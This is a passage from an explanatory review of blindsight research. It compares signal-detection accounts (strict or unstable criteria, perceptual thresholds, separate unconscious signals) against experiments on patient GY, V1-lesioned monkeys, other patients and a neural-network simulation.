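The person now misses 93% of targets in a yes-no task but still gets 86% right in forced choice. The miss rate depends heavily on the noise. With d′ still at 1.5, the person would say "yes" to about three targets in a million if the injury also halved the noise, and to 31% if it increased the noise by half. Forced choice would stay at 86% either way, so two patients who guess equally well could differ greatly in how often they report or act on anything.

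A new criterion would not necessarily make the person more active at home. If d′ is 1.5 and targets appear on 1% of occasions, the best criterion is about 3.1, which is even stricter than the old one, and the person would act on only 1% of targets. We therefore can't tell from everyday inaction whether a patient has failed to update the criterion or has updated it perfectly. Yes-no tasks in which targets are common are more useful, because an up-to-date criterion should be much less strict there.

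An out-of-date cut-off also explains low confidence, but not why confidence would be a poor guide to accuracy. Consider a task of telling left from right, in which the person feels sure whenever their internal response is more than 2 standard deviations from the neutral point. If d′ falls from 6 to 1.5, the share of trials on which they feel sure falls from 84% to 11%. At the lower d′, they are right on 97% of the trials where they feel sure and 75% of the others, so their confidence is low but still predicts accuracy.

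The cut-off must also be unstable to explain the rest. Phillips reproduces a diagram from Ko and Lau that shows how criterion jitter, or movement of the criterion from trial to trial, lowers measured sensitivity in yes-no tasks. If the cut-off for feeling sure moves in the same way, confidence becomes a worse guide to accuracy. A brain with a poor estimate of its own signals would plausibly have trouble holding a criterion steady, but a patient could have either an outdated criterion or an unstable one without the other.

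GY's case is evidence against the idea that patients haven't had time to adjust. Michel and Lau point out that after years of living with his blind field and taking part in experiments, he still couldn't tell which of his answers there were right, and they suspect there is a limit to what he could have learned. The monkey Helen, who had years of practice and no intact field to fall back on, moved about freely. This difference would make sense if the brain updates its estimate only when it has to use the damaged vision and gets feedback on whether it was right. If so, training with feedback should make patients act more often, especially if it covers situations in which they would otherwise rely on the sighted field.

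*Deflating inflation*, a 2019 critique, objects that Ko and Lau assume without argument that criteria and confidence ratings reveal what patients experience. Ko and Lau had written that conscious experience is hard to define clearly, so they set out to explain patterns of behaviour that presumably reflect it. The objection matters if their model is supposed to explain consciousness. It matters much less if the model is used to explain inaction, because inaction is itself a pattern of behaviour.

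### A threshold for experience

An injury may leave a perceptual criterion set too high, as well as the response criterion. Michel and Lau argue that the visual system has a perceptual criterion, a threshold that a signal must pass before the person experiences anything, and that it is very strict in blindsight patients.

Michel and Lau start from the fact that the visual system is always active. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but people don't have faint experiences of elephants all day. Some activity must therefore be too weak to produce any experience, wherever the person sets the criterion for saying "yes". They admit that this is controversial and that memory may be different, since a stranger's face can seem slightly familiar even when we correctly say we have never seen it before.

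A reward for saying "no" would make people say it more often without changing what they see. An injury that weakened the signals could produce the same answers by leaving most signals below the perceptual criterion. Signal detection theory alone cannot distinguish these cases, because its formulas contain only one criterion, c.

Michel and Lau use the distinction to explain why patients rarely act unless prompted. In everyday life, people respond to what they see, so the response criterion stays close to the perceptual one. Blind-field signals rarely reach either criterion, so the patient does nothing. When an experimenter insists on a guess, the patient lowers the response criterion but not the perceptual one, and can then answer correctly about things they don't experience. They also no longer have an experience to guide where they set the response criterion, which may be why it is unstable.

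Their evidence comes mostly from healthy people and animals. Several illusions change c in ways that are hard to attribute to a decision about how to answer. In the stream-bounce effect, for example, a sound makes two moving discs appear to bounce off each other instead of passing. Martin Rolfs and colleagues found that people adapt to the effect only in the part of the visual field where they have been seeing it, which researchers usually take as a sign that perception has changed. People's judgements can also show two opposite biases at once. Matthias Fritsche and colleagues found that a stimulus looks less like the previous one than it really is, while people's decisions tend to be more like their previous decisions.

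When visual areas are more excitable just before a stimulus, people also say "yes" more often and give higher ratings of visibility and confidence, but they are no better at telling stimuli apart. In mice, Miaomiao Jin and Lindsey Glickfeld used light to control V1 neurons, which shifted the criterion in both directions but had little effect on sensitivity. They did this unpredictably from one presentation to the next, and Michel and Lau argue that animals cannot change a decision strategy that quickly. Another group made monkeys readier to report a target by manipulating the superior colliculus, which is on one of the routes that bypass V1.

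These results make it hard to maintain that every change in c is a change in how someone has decided to answer, but they do not establish that there is a threshold for experience. If the light added the same small amount to every internal response, on blank and target trials alike, both response distributions would shift together. The animal would say "yes" more often while d′ stayed the same, and measured c would fall even though no criterion had moved. The mice and monkeys also couldn't say whether anything looked different to them.

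Phillips had considered perceptual criteria in the paper that Michel and Lau were answering, and thought a single criterion was simpler. Any theory needs a response criterion, and if that is enough to explain blindsight, there is no reason to add a perceptual one. He noted that signal detection theory had replaced older theories in which perception had a fixed threshold, and was wary of bringing the threshold back. He also thought instructions and rewards were much more likely to change how patients respond than what they perceive.

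But Phillips accepted that his argument from simplicity would fail if there were independent reasons to believe in perceptual criteria. Michel and Lau present the illusions and the stimulation experiments as such reasons. They also object that if every criterion effect is treated as a difference in how people answer, no experiment could show that awareness differs between two conditions with equal sensitivity. That is a fair complaint, but their own view has a similar difficulty, because it is hard to see what would show that a signal just below the perceptual criterion is not faintly experienced.

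Both theories explain why patients rarely act unprompted. When encouragement or a reward makes a patient act more often, on Phillips's view the patient is acting on dim sight that they previously disregarded, whereas on Michel and Lau's view the patient may just be more willing to act on a guess.

### A separate signal for guesses

According to the traditional view of blindsight, as Phillips reconstructs it, the injury destroys the conscious signal that patients need to report what they see. An unconscious signal survives and guides their answers when they are forced to guess.

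Experimenters can distinguish two signals, one conscious and one unconscious, from a single signal with a strict criterion. Suppose the conscious signal has a d′ of 0 and the unconscious one a d′ of 2. The patient scores 92% in forced choice but says "yes" to targets no more often than to blanks. A patient with a single signal with a d′ of 2 and a strict criterion would also score 92%. This patient would rarely say "yes", but would nearly always be responding to a target when they did. Researchers found that GY was less sensitive to static targets in yes-no tasks than in forced choice, which supports two signals unless criterion jitter can explain the difference.

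On the two-signal view, patients don't act unprompted because the surviving signal can't start an action. But the view has difficulty explaining why an experimenter's question would enable it to do so. Patients make slow, deliberate choices when asked, and Phillips finds it puzzling that information available for such a choice could not be used flexibly. A surviving signal that guides movement automatically would explain how TN steered round obstacles, but not how DB told an X from an O.

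Phillips also argues that if there were two signals, we would have no reason to expect reports of awareness to rise and fall with performance. This is less clear, because a brighter stimulus could strengthen both signals if the injury had damaged the conscious one without destroying it. Reports of awareness and accuracy would then rise together. A better test is to repeat the same stimulus many times and see whether patients guess more accurately on the trials where they report some awareness.

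All four theories predict good prompted guesses. Their other predictions differ more, but those about unprompted action are mostly inferences, because the theories were meant mainly to explain what patients do in experiments.

| Theory | Reports of awareness | Confidence | Unprompted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak conscious signal, strict response criterion | Rare, but more frequent if instructions or rewards loosen the criterion | Low, but higher for correct answers | Rare, but more frequent when targets are likely or a miss is costly |
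| Criterion not updated since the injury | Rare until the brain adjusts to the weaker signals | Low, and a poor guide to accuracy if the criterion is unstable | Rare, but more frequent after practice with feedback |
| Strict perceptual criterion | Rare; looser instructions produce more "yes" answers without more experience | Low, because confidence usually follows experience | Rare, because people normally act on what they experience |
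| Separate unconscious signal | None, or unrelated to the accuracy of guesses | Unrelated to accuracy | None, apart from automatic movements |

### A simulated injury

A computer simulation suggests that good guesses and useless confidence may not require two signals. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained 100 artificial neural networks to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as a 3 and a 9, in noisy images. Each network had two outputs that depended on the same earlier layers, one for its choice of digit and one for the probability that this choice was correct.

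After training the networks, the researchers simulated the loss of V1 by multiplying all the activity in the first layer by 0.01. The remaining activity represented signals that reach the rest of the brain by other routes. They did not retrain the networks. In undamaged networks, meta-d′ was about equal to d′. The damaged networks still had a substantial d′, but their meta-d′ was close to zero, so their confidence barely distinguished correct choices from errors.

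The damaged networks also had low confidence, but that was not the reason for their low meta-d′. Webb and colleagues chose new cut-offs for high and low confidence after the damage, so outdated cut-offs did not push all the ratings into the lowest category. The fault was in how the later layers turned a weak signal into confidence.

The way the undamaged networks worked may explain this. Their choice depended on which side of a boundary the internal response fell, and their confidence depended on how far it was from the boundary in either direction. A very small signal may still push the response slightly to the correct side. But to produce high confidence for both a clear 3 and a clear 9, the later layers have to treat opposite extremes alike, and they may be unable to do that when all responses fall within a narrow range.

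The simulation shows that damage at an early stage, with no later relearning, can be enough to separate performance from self-monitoring. This may not be what happens in patients, because the networks had none of the brain's feedback connections and no chance to adapt to the damage, whereas GY had decades. Webb and colleagues note that some patient data suggest a meta-d′ that is reduced but above zero, and that their model can produce this too. Because the model can fit either result, fitting one of them gives it only limited support.

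The damaged networks also had to choose a digit on every trial. They couldn't answer that nothing was there or decline to choose, so the simulation covers prompted guesses and confidence but not inaction. Covering inaction would require an extra rule, such as acting only when confidence is high. A damaged network that followed this rule and kept its old standard for high confidence would rarely act, and when it did, it would be no more likely to be right than when it was guessing.

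## Detection tests that separate sensitivity from criterion

If a strict criterion fully explained blindsight, patients would be reluctant to say "yes" in a yes-no task, but they would be as sensitive in it as in a forced choice about the same stimuli. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested this on the patient GY in studies published in 1997 and 1998. He was less sensitive in the yes-no task than in the forced choice when the targets were stationary, but equally sensitive in both when they moved.

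This matters for unprompted action because people rarely face forced choices outside the laboratory. Someone walking down a street has to make a yes-no decision about whether there is anything to avoid on the blind side. If patients are less sensitive in yes-no tasks, they have worse evidence for such decisions than their forced-choice scores suggest.

### Putting both tasks on the same scale

A forced choice is easier than a yes-no task even with normal vision, because the person can compare two intervals. Someone with a d′ of 2 gets 92% right in forced choice, answering "first" on 92% of trials with the target in the first interval and on 8% of trials with it in the second. The z values of these rates are 1.41 and −1.41, so the raw sensitivity is the difference, 2.83, which is √2 times too large. Experimenters therefore divide forced-choice sensitivity by √2 before comparing it with the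 yes-no figure.

The yes-no figure can also mislead, and the problem is serious for a patient with an extreme criterion. The usual formula for d′ assumes that responses to targets and to blanks have the same spread, and Michel and Lau point out that in detection tasks they often don't. Suppose responses to blanks average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and responses to targets average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If a person says "yes" to anything above 1, the formula gives a d′ of 1.7. If they say "yes" only above 3, it gives 2.3, though their vision hasn't changed.

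The remedy is to measure hits and false alarms at several criteria, for instance by asking for graded answers or by changing how often targets appear. Plotting the two rates against each other gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). Its shape shows how the two spreads differ, so the experimenter can calculate a sensitivity that allows for the difference. One such measure, Da, divides the distance between the averages by a kind of average of the two standard deviations. In the example, Da is about 1.6 wherever the person sets the criterion.

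### Still targets and moving targets

In their 1997 study, Azzopardi and Cowey estimated sensitivity to a static target from full ROC curves. In GY's blind field, his corrected forced-choice sensitivity was significantly higher than his yes-no sensitivity. The healthy people they tested showed no such gap, and according to Michel and Lau, GY showed none in his sighted field.

A change of criterion only moves a person along the same ROC curve, raising or lowering hits and false alarms together. A stricter criterion in the yes-no task therefore could not have produced GY's result if it stayed constant. Derrien and colleagues give the usual interpretation, that some of the information in the blind field is available only for forced choices and is not conscious.

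The 1998 study supported the criterion account much better. GY's criterion was strict in the yes-no task (1.867) but close to 0 in forced choice and in a "yes or guess" task, in which he said "yes" if he saw a target and otherwise guessed whether there had been one. As Phillips notes, Azzopardi and Cowey calculated that a difference this large would make someone look blind in the yes-no task and sighted in forced choice if d′ was above about 1. With a d′ of 1 and GY's yes-no criterion, a person would say "yes" to 9% of targets and 1% of blanks. If half the trials had targets, they would be correct 54% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 76% in forced choice.

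GY's sensitivity to moving targets did not differ between the tasks. Azzopardi and Cowey accepted that, for these targets, blindsight might only be a patient using different criteria in different tests.

Moving targets may differ from still ones in more than movement, which makes it hard to conclude that patients have ordinary weak vision for movement and unconscious vision for everything else. *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* (2001) warns that experimenters have not always used moving and stationary stimuli that are equally easy to detect with normal vision. It also notes that a moving target can be so salient that it's hard to tell whether a patient is really blind to it.

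The √2 correction is open to question too. According to Phillips, the earliest work on the relation between the two tasks, by Jacob Nachmias in 1981, found that healthy people's sensitivities did not match as the rule requires. A 2008 review by Yaffa Yeshurun, Marisa Carrasco and Laurence Maloney found little reason to rely on the rule, and their own experiment added evidence against it.

Michel and Lau reply that some of these failures may come from poor estimates of yes-no sensitivity, made without full ROC curves. They also stress how selective GY's result was. If √2 were the wrong number, the comparison should also have gone wrong in his sighted field and for moving targets. This is a good answer to a general doubt about the rule, but a weaker one to the possibility that the rule fails for particular stimuli, such as a static target in a damaged field.

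### A criterion that won't stay still

ROC curves account for a strict criterion but not for one that varies. In *Why is blindsight blind?*, Azzopardi and Cowey (2001) proposed a varying criterion as an explanation of their earlier finding, and Phillips builds on this proposal.

Suppose a person's criterion shifts a little from one trial to the next. A response of a given strength will sometimes get a "yes" and sometimes a "no", just as if the response itself had varied. Over a whole session, criterion jitter therefore has the same effect as extra noise in the signal. If j is the standard deviation of the jitter, in units of the ordinary noise, then

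measured yes-no d′ = true d′ / √(1 + j²)

In forced choice the person compares the two intervals, so criterion jitter doesn't lower accuracy. A person with a true d′ of 2 whose criterion varies as much as the noise (j = 1) will have a measured yes-no d′ of 1.4 but still get 92% right in forced choice. For the measured d′ to fall to half the true value, j must be about 1.7, which is a very unsteady criterion.

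The evidence that GY's criterion jitters comes from the order of his answers. If a criterion depends on what has just happened, one answer should help to predict the next. Azzopardi and Cowey used Michel Treisman and Thomas Williams's 1984 theory, in which two processes keep adjusting the criterion. One pulls it towards the average strength of recent signals, so that it doesn't drift to an extreme. The other lowers it slightly after a "yes", since whatever was there a moment ago is probably still there.

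In healthy observers, the stabilising and tracking processes balance each other. Phillips reports that GY's answers to certain stimuli depended on his previous answers in the way one would expect if his tracking process were weak and his stabilising process were noisy or overcorrecting. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that GY might have lost the sense of how visual input continues from moment to moment, because he has so little experience of it in his blind field.

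These dependencies are good evidence that GY's criterion moved. That shift explains the whole gap between the tasks only if it was large enough, and showing this requires an estimate of j as well as a pattern in the answers.

Something other than jitter could also produce such a gap. Miyoshi and Lau suggested in 2020 that the damaged system might add the same noise to both intervals of a forced choice. This noise cancels when the person compares the intervals but remains when they judge one alone, so its effect follows the same formula as jitter's. Phillips grants that this is possible but sees no reason to expect shared noise in blindsight.

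Jitter could make a cautious person act even less often if they become stricter to avoid needless actions. With a d′ of 2 and a steady c of 2, a person acts on 16% of targets and on one blank in 740. With j = 1 and the same average criterion, they act on 24% of targets but also on one blank in 59. To get back to one blank in 740, they must become so strict that they act on only 6% of targets. Their forced-choice score is 92% in all three cases.

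### Missing or unfamiliar experience

Phillips and Michel and Lau agree that jitter may be what lowered GY's yes-no sensitivity. They disagree about why his criterion was unstable.

Phillips thinks the cause is lack of practice. He draws on later work by Martin Lages and Treisman, who proposed that people keep a criterion stable by using records of similar judgements from the distant past. People judge all their lives whether things are upright, so their standard for vertical is stable. Their standard for a tilt of exactly 13 degrees is much less stable, because hardly anyone has practised judging it. Phillips argues that patients rely on their sighted field in daily life and so have no stock of past judgements about static things in the blind field. In his view, they do experience these things, but the experience is unfamiliar.

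Michel and Lau think patients have no experience of static targets, and so have nothing to guide where they set the criterion for them. GY reported being aware of some moving targets, which would explain why his criterion was steadier for moving targets.

Phillips allows that patients may make some everyday use of movement in the blind field, which would let him explain the difference between still and moving targets. Michel and Lau call this plausible but speculative. They know of no evidence that patients use the blind field in everyday life, let alone that they use it more for moving things.

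GY's history also poses a problem for Phillips's account. Experimenters had been testing GY's blind field since he was 22, and he was about 40 when the 1997 study was published. If records of past judgements stabilise a criterion, he should have had plenty from those tests. Phillips could reply that thousands of trials are few compared with a lifetime of seeing, and that a patient who treats the task as pointless guesswork may not learn much from it.

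Ko and Lau's model suggests another way jitter could arise. They simulated an observer that used a simple rule to learn where to set its criterion. The criterion failed to settle at the best value after a sudden, large loss of sensitivity, but it did so after a gradual loss. Phillips finds this demonstration useful but wants a reason to think that brains use this rule. He also suspects that some of the result comes from a workaround the programmers added for cases where the criterion became infinite.

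Phillips's account predicts that a long course of random feedback will make healthy people's criteria unstable, though he concedes that this might take 35 hours. It also predicts instability when a mask leaves healthy people with vision that is both very poor and of a kind they have never had to use. If these people say they see something and their criteria are still unstable, a lack of conscious experience can't be the only cause of the instability.

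If jitter does account for the whole gap, Michel and Lau argue, Phillips faces a new problem. When GY does equally well in both fields in forced choice, the underlying signals would probably be equally detectable too. They then ask what makes the blind-field experience so much poorer, and why GY doesn't acknowledge it. Phillips answers that equally useful signals can look quite different, as they do to his colour-blind driver at a stop light. But that makes his case rest more on what patients say the experience is like than on measured sensitivity.

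In *Who's afraid of response bias?*, Megan Peters, Tony Ro and Hakwan Lau agree that a person who reports seeing nothing may still have some experience, but warn that researchers can mislead themselves by trying to remove every effect of the criterion. If brain damage has altered a perceptual criterion, the effects they remove may include the loss of awareness they set out to study.

### Monkeys tested in both ways

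The monkeys touched the "blank" square for flashes they could locate, which could mean either that their sensitivity had fallen or that their criterion had risen. Yoshida and Isa (2015) measured both sensitivity and criterion in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, using the same target for the two tasks in the same session.

They trained two Japanese macaques, T and A, and then removed the left V1 of each. In the forced-choice task, a small spot of light appeared in one of two places and the monkey earned juice by looking at it. In the yes-no task, the spot appeared on only some trials. On the others, the monkey earned juice by keeping its eyes on the centre for 0.7 seconds.

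The two tasks might also have given different results for any faint target, so Yoshida and Isa ran them in the sighted field with the contrast reduced from 0.7 to 0.05, which made forced choice about as hard there as in the blind field. The table shows the results when 30% of the yes-no trials had a target. The expected rates assume that a monkey either finds the target or guesses between two places, so 94% correct means finding it 88% of the time.

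| | Monkey T | Monkey A |
|---|---|---|
| Blind field: correct in forced choice | 94% | 92% |
| Blind field: targets found in yes-no task | 51% | 58% |
| Blind field: rate expected from forced choice | 88% | 85% |
| Sighted field, faint target: correct in forced choice | 83% | 91% |
| Sighted field, faint target: found in yes-no task | 70% | 84% |
| Sighted field, faint target: rate expected from forced choice | 67% | 82% |

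The monkeys found far fewer targets than expected only in the blind field. Nearly all their eye movements began within 0.35 seconds, so they weren't simply running out of time.

These percentages still depend on the criterion, so Yoshida and Isa also varied how often targets appeared and plotted ROC curves from more than 10,000 blind-field trials. Sensitivity, measured as Da, was above zero in both tasks, but it was significantly lower in the yes-no task than in forced choice for both monkeys, even after the √2 correction. For faint targets in the sighted field, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the tasks.

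So the pattern in GY's results for static targets doesn't depend on one man's history. But GY leaned heavily towards "no", whereas the monkeys leaned towards "yes" in the blind field. When half the trials had a target, the best policy was to look towards the spot whenever a target was more likely than not. Both monkeys tended to look even when a blank was about twice as likely, although the tendency was statistically clear only in T.

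Yoshida and Isa attribute this to the purpose of the answers. GY was reporting whether he saw something, while the monkeys were responding to earn juice. They compare the monkeys' task to "yes or guess", in which GY's strictness disappeared. So losing V1 doesn't by itself make an animal strict in every task. An observer can also have lower yes-no sensitivity without being strict, so an account of blindsight that explains the lower sensitivity doesn't necessarily explain the strictness, or vice versa.

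Jitter in the criterion could have lowered the monkeys' sensitivity too. They sensibly raised their criteria as targets became rarer and lowered them as targets became more common, but a criterion can be right on average and still vary from trial to trial. Lack of practice wouldn't obviously explain such jitter, because the main tests took place 16 to 24 months after surgery and every correct answer earned juice.

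Yoshida and Isa think the gap may mean that the monkeys had no awareness of the targets. They reason partly from GY, who showed a gap for static targets but not for moving ones, which can give patients a feeling that something happened. The inference is only as strong as the interpretation of GY's results. Researchers can assess a monkey's awareness only indirectly, as *Protocol for making an animal model of “blindsight” in macaque monkeys* acknowledges.

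### Choosing the empty place

In *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008), Navindra Persaud and Cowey tried to avoid both reports and criteria by asking GY to choose the place *without* the patch of stripes. As contrast rose, he got better at this in his sighted field but worse in his blind field. At high contrast in his blind field, he chose the patch's actual location on 62% of trials when told to avoid it and 64% when told to choose it.

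GY's error rate in this task was 62%, which is worse than chance, although Derrien and colleagues describe him as performing at chance. If he had performed at chance, he might have had no usable information about the patch. Since he picked the wrong place more often than that, he must have had some information, and it led him to the wrong answer.

Persaud and Cowey argued that response bias couldn't explain this, because GY never had to say whether he saw anything. But Phillips suggests that GY chose as usual unless he saw the stripes. If so, GY would still have needed a criterion for deciding when to switch.

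To calculate what that rule would produce, suppose each place generates an internal response and GY picks the place with the stronger one. When told to avoid the patch, he still picks that place unless its response is more than 2.1 standard deviations above the average for an empty place, in which case he picks the other. His yes-no criterion from 1998 would put the cut-off at about that level for a weak patch.

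| d′ of the patch | Picks its place when told to pick it | Picks its place when told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 65% |
| 2 | 92% | 48% |
| 3 | 98% | 18% |

At a d′ of 0.5, the rule gives 64% and 60%, close to GY's 64% and 62%. Errors also rise with contrast at first, as his did, because a slightly stronger patch is chosen more often but still rarely passes the cut-off. In the sighted field, with a lower cut-off, he would switch much sooner.

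This shows that GY's errors don't prove unconscious vision. It doesn't show that he used the rule, because the criterion is borrowed from a different experiment and two percentages are easy to fit. The rule also implies that errors should fall again once the patch is strong enough, but the traditional view can predict the same, since very strong stimuli are the ones GY sometimes says he is aware of.

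### How typical GY is

Nearly all the human evidence in this dispute comes from one man, GY. Brain imaging shows that his visual connections have reorganised since his childhood injury. He also reads the research about himself and knows that much of its interest depends on his not seeing. Phillips thinks this could make him reluctant to say that he sees. Such reluctance would not as easily explain why his yes-no sensitivity is lower for static targets only.

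Researchers can study more people by using magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the early visual cortex of healthy volunteers, which produces similar effects. But *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* notes that some critics attribute apparent blindsight to response bias in these volunteers too.

Results from other patients suggest that GY's criterion is unusual. Phillips made rough estimates for two people with V1 damage, GN and FB, from data that Dominic ffytche and Semir Zeki published in 2011. Their d′ values were about 1.8 and 1.2, and their criteria were only about 0.3 and 0.4. At those values, GN would say "yes" to 73% of targets and FB to 58%.

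GN and FB nearly always say that they see the stimuli, so they don't have blindsight in the sense used here. Researchers apply the term "blindsight" to people who deny seeing things they can detect, and a strict criterion is one cause of such denials. Some of the strictness found in blindsight may therefore come from how researchers select cases, which makes GY's strictness less reliable as evidence about V1 damage. The definition doesn't require a patient to be more sensitive in forced choice than in a yes-no task, so selection by that definition can't explain that gap.

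## What patients report and how they bet

Researchers rely on patients' answers to decide whether a field is blind, and a small change to the question can change the answers. In 2001 Stoerig and Barth mapped GY's blind field twice with the same bright white spots. He pressed a button almost nowhere in the blind field when told to press if he saw something, but across much of it when told to press if he was aware of something. Phillips reproduces the two maps and mentions a similar patient, EY. Weiskrantz wrote in 1980 that EY was "densely blind" when he had to report seeing a light, but that his field was "practically full" when he only had to report being aware of something.

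GY's injury and the spots were the same both times, so the wording must have changed his answers. Phillips thinks GY has a stricter criterion for "seeing" than for "awareness", because whatever he experiences in the blind field lacks the colours and shapes of ordinary sight. If Phillips is right, GY should sometimes say that he sees, and not just that he is aware.

He has done so. In 1997 Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a small black disc in one of two short intervals and asked him which interval it appeared in. In one condition they told him where the disc would appear. At two places in his blind field, 9 and 12 degrees from the centre of gaze, he was right on 98% and 97% of trials and reported awareness on 65% and 62%. He said he was "mostly aware" of the targets and was "seeing a lot".

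The same numbers show how accurate he was when he denied awareness. At the first place, he denied it on 35% of trials but made errors on only 2% of all trials. Even if every error came when he denied awareness, he was right on at least 94% of those trials. A single signal could produce this result, though it looks like a striking case of unconscious vision. If the signal is strong enough for 98% accuracy and 65% of targets pass the cut-off for reporting awareness, the person will still be right on about 94% of the trials where they deny awareness.

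In 1998, Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche looked for such a gap between accuracy and awareness by testing GY on the direction of moving stimuli in blocks of 50 trials. They calculated how accurate he would be if he was right whenever he reported awareness and guessed the rest of the time. For example, someone who reported awareness on 40% of trials would score 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, or 70%. By this calculation, GY would have scored about 82% in the 1997 experiment, but he scored 98%. In most of the 1998 blocks, he either reported no awareness and performed at chance, or reported awareness and did correspondingly better. But in one cluster of blocks, he reported no awareness and still performed well above chance.

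Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that GY was bored or tired in those blocks and had stopped bothering to report awareness. Kentridge suggested that GY was trying to work out what the experimenters expected. Either explanation would make the reports a poor record of his experience. GY also said that his awareness of some low-contrast stimuli should score "minus one or minus two". Phillips takes this to mean that some of what GY called unawareness was very dim awareness, since complete unawareness has no degrees.

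### Scales with more than two answers

A yes-no question about awareness doesn't let patients report that an experience was faint or peculiar. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, compared such a question with a four-point scale in GR, a 31-year-old woman who had lost sight in the upper right of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. The points were "clear image", "almost clear image", "weak glimpse" and "not seen". A weak glimpse meant that something was there but she had no idea what it was.

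On each trial GR had to say whether a triangle, a circle or a square had appeared, so she would be right a third of the time by guessing. The table shows her results for 33 blind-field stimuli with each method.

| GR's report | Number of stimuli | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no question: seen | 7 | 6 |
| Yes-no question: not seen | 26 | 12 |
| Scale: clear image | 7 | 7 |
| Scale: almost clear image | 11 | 8 |
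| Scale: weak glimpse | 12 | 3 |
| Scale: not seen | 3 | 0 |

She identified 18 stimuli correctly with each method. Her reports of awareness significantly predicted which answers were right when she used the scale, much as they did in her sighted field, but not when she answered yes or no. She said "seen" seven times with the yes-no question and "clear image" seven times with the scale, which suggests that she had been saying "seen" only for clear images. Overgaard and colleagues concluded that her threshold for reporting awareness had been too high and that her vision was degraded but conscious.

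The experiment was small, however, and GR may not have had blindsight. Someone guessing among three shapes would get 12 or more out of 26 right about one time in eight. Phillips also acknowledges doubts about whether GR was relying on surviving visual cortex.

*Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016) points out another problem with the design. The 33 stimuli appeared at 11 places, for between 0.06 and 1 second. GR may have had clear images and answered correctly when exposures were long and at better-preserved places, and done neither for the other stimuli. Reports and accuracy would then be correlated even if each had a different cause.

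Mazzi and colleagues used one place, one duration and far more trials. Their patient, SL, had lost all of her left V1 to a stroke more than five years earlier. She completed 320 trials for each of five features, choosing between two options each time and then saying whether she had perceived the feature or guessed.

| Feature | Trials SL called guesses | Correct on those trials (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
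| Orientation of stripes | 99% | 57% |
| Colour | 99% | 60% |
| Contrast | 56% | 61% |
| Movement of a striped pattern | 98% | 53% (not significant) |
| Movement of a bar | 90% | 55% |

By the usual definition, SL had blindsight for every feature except the movement of the striped pattern, although the effects were small. In a second experiment, she rated the clarity of her visual experience on a version of GR's scale, and she was above chance only when she reported some experience. Phillips infers that she had a weak experience during many of her earlier "guesses".

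The question changed along with the scale. In the first experiment, SL said whether she perceived *the feature*, such as the tilt of the stripes. Later she rated the clarity of her visual experience. If she glimpsed something but saw no tilt, she would have reported a "guess" in the first experiment and a weak experience in the later one, even if she applied the same standard in both. Dividing the trials among more ratings also leaves fewer trials for each, which makes a small ability harder to detect. For example, 57 correct answers in 100 trials with no experience would not differ significantly from guessing.

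Michel and Lau make a more damaging objection. They say SL was at chance in four of the five tasks, yet reported awareness on more than half the trials. If they are right, they must be referring to the experiment with the graded scale, because in the first experiment even her guesses were above chance for four features. Most of her reported awareness would then not have helped her tell the stimuli apart.

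### Knowing that something happened

Patients may be aware that something has appeared without being aware of what it is. Michel and Lau share Alan Cowey's view that patients can learn this from the side effects of a stimulus. For example, if a flash on the blind side tends to set off a small eye movement, the patient may learn to recognise how that movement feels. GY could then truthfully press for "aware" but not for "see". He would respond to stimuli across more of his blind field when Stoerig and Barth changed the wording from "see" to "aware", even if his criterion for seeing stayed the same.

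SL's descriptions fit this reading. In *Lights from the Dark* (2017), she was right on 66% of trials with moving stimuli in her blind field. She reported feeling that something had appeared, but had no idea which way the stripes ran.

GY's answers about colour show how a patient might use such feelings. Brogaard and Gatzia's *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception* describes experiments by Iona Alexander and Cowey in which GY could name a patch as red or green almost perfectly. He said he judged by the strength of the feeling he had when the patch appeared. When the experimenters uncovered the patch slowly, or had him open his eyes after it was already there, he lost both the feeling and the ability. According to Phillips, GY's score for telling red from blue fell from 92% to 48% when he opened his eyes on a colour that was already showing.

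Brogaard and Gatzia compare this to a football match where Swedish fans have painted their faces blue and yellow and Danish fans red and white. You can pick out the Swedes by the paint, but you don't see their nationality. If you learn that half the fans have swapped colours, you will stop trusting the paint. GY likewise had a conscious feeling that happened to go with red, and he worked out the colour from it. Brogaard and Gatzia conclude that his perception of colour was unconscious, even though the feeling was conscious. Brogaard (2011), in *Are there unconscious perceptual processes?*, had already argued that people with blindsight have a non-visual kind of cognitive awareness.

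Phillips thinks the same colour experiments show that GY experiences part of his blind field as standing out from its surroundings, without any colour or shape, and he counts that as seeing. Both sides accept that GY felt something when the patch came on and that he did not experience red, but they disagree about whether the feeling was visual.

GY's own descriptions leave it unclear whether he consciously sees anything in his blind field. Brogaard and Gatzia recount that he first described moving things there as a shadow. He later called the experience a feeling and said the shadow had been a metaphor, and later still he spoke of "a black shadow moving on a black background".

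Stoerig and Barth tried to avoid the problem of description by looking for a stimulus in GY's sighted field that resembled what he experienced in the blind one. They found that a faint moving texture matched a moving bar in the blind field, and he judged direction and orientation about equally well with both. This is good evidence that his experience of movement was visual, since he was comparing it with something he could see. They found no match for stationary stimuli. Whenever the sighted-field stimulus was strong enough to be visible, GY called it "visual" and said it didn't match what he was aware of in the blind field.

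Michel and Lau argue that awareness without specific content cannot explain how patients tell specific features apart. The colour experiments weaken this argument, because a feeling that varies in strength is enough to choose between two known options. DB did something similar in the 1970s, saying "green" when he had a stronger feeling that something was there. But Michel and Lau cite Weiskrantz's observation that DB sometimes did better when the experimenters arranged conditions so that he acknowledged no experience at all. That is hard to explain if he was relying on the feeling to choose his answers.

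A feeling of this kind might make someone turn their head to look, but it would support much less unprompted action than ordinary sight. It depends on a sudden change, and most of what people need at home, such as cups and door handles, stays where it is. Patients could therefore be aware of events in the blind field, have no unusual reluctance to act on them, and still rarely act unprompted.

### Groups of patients

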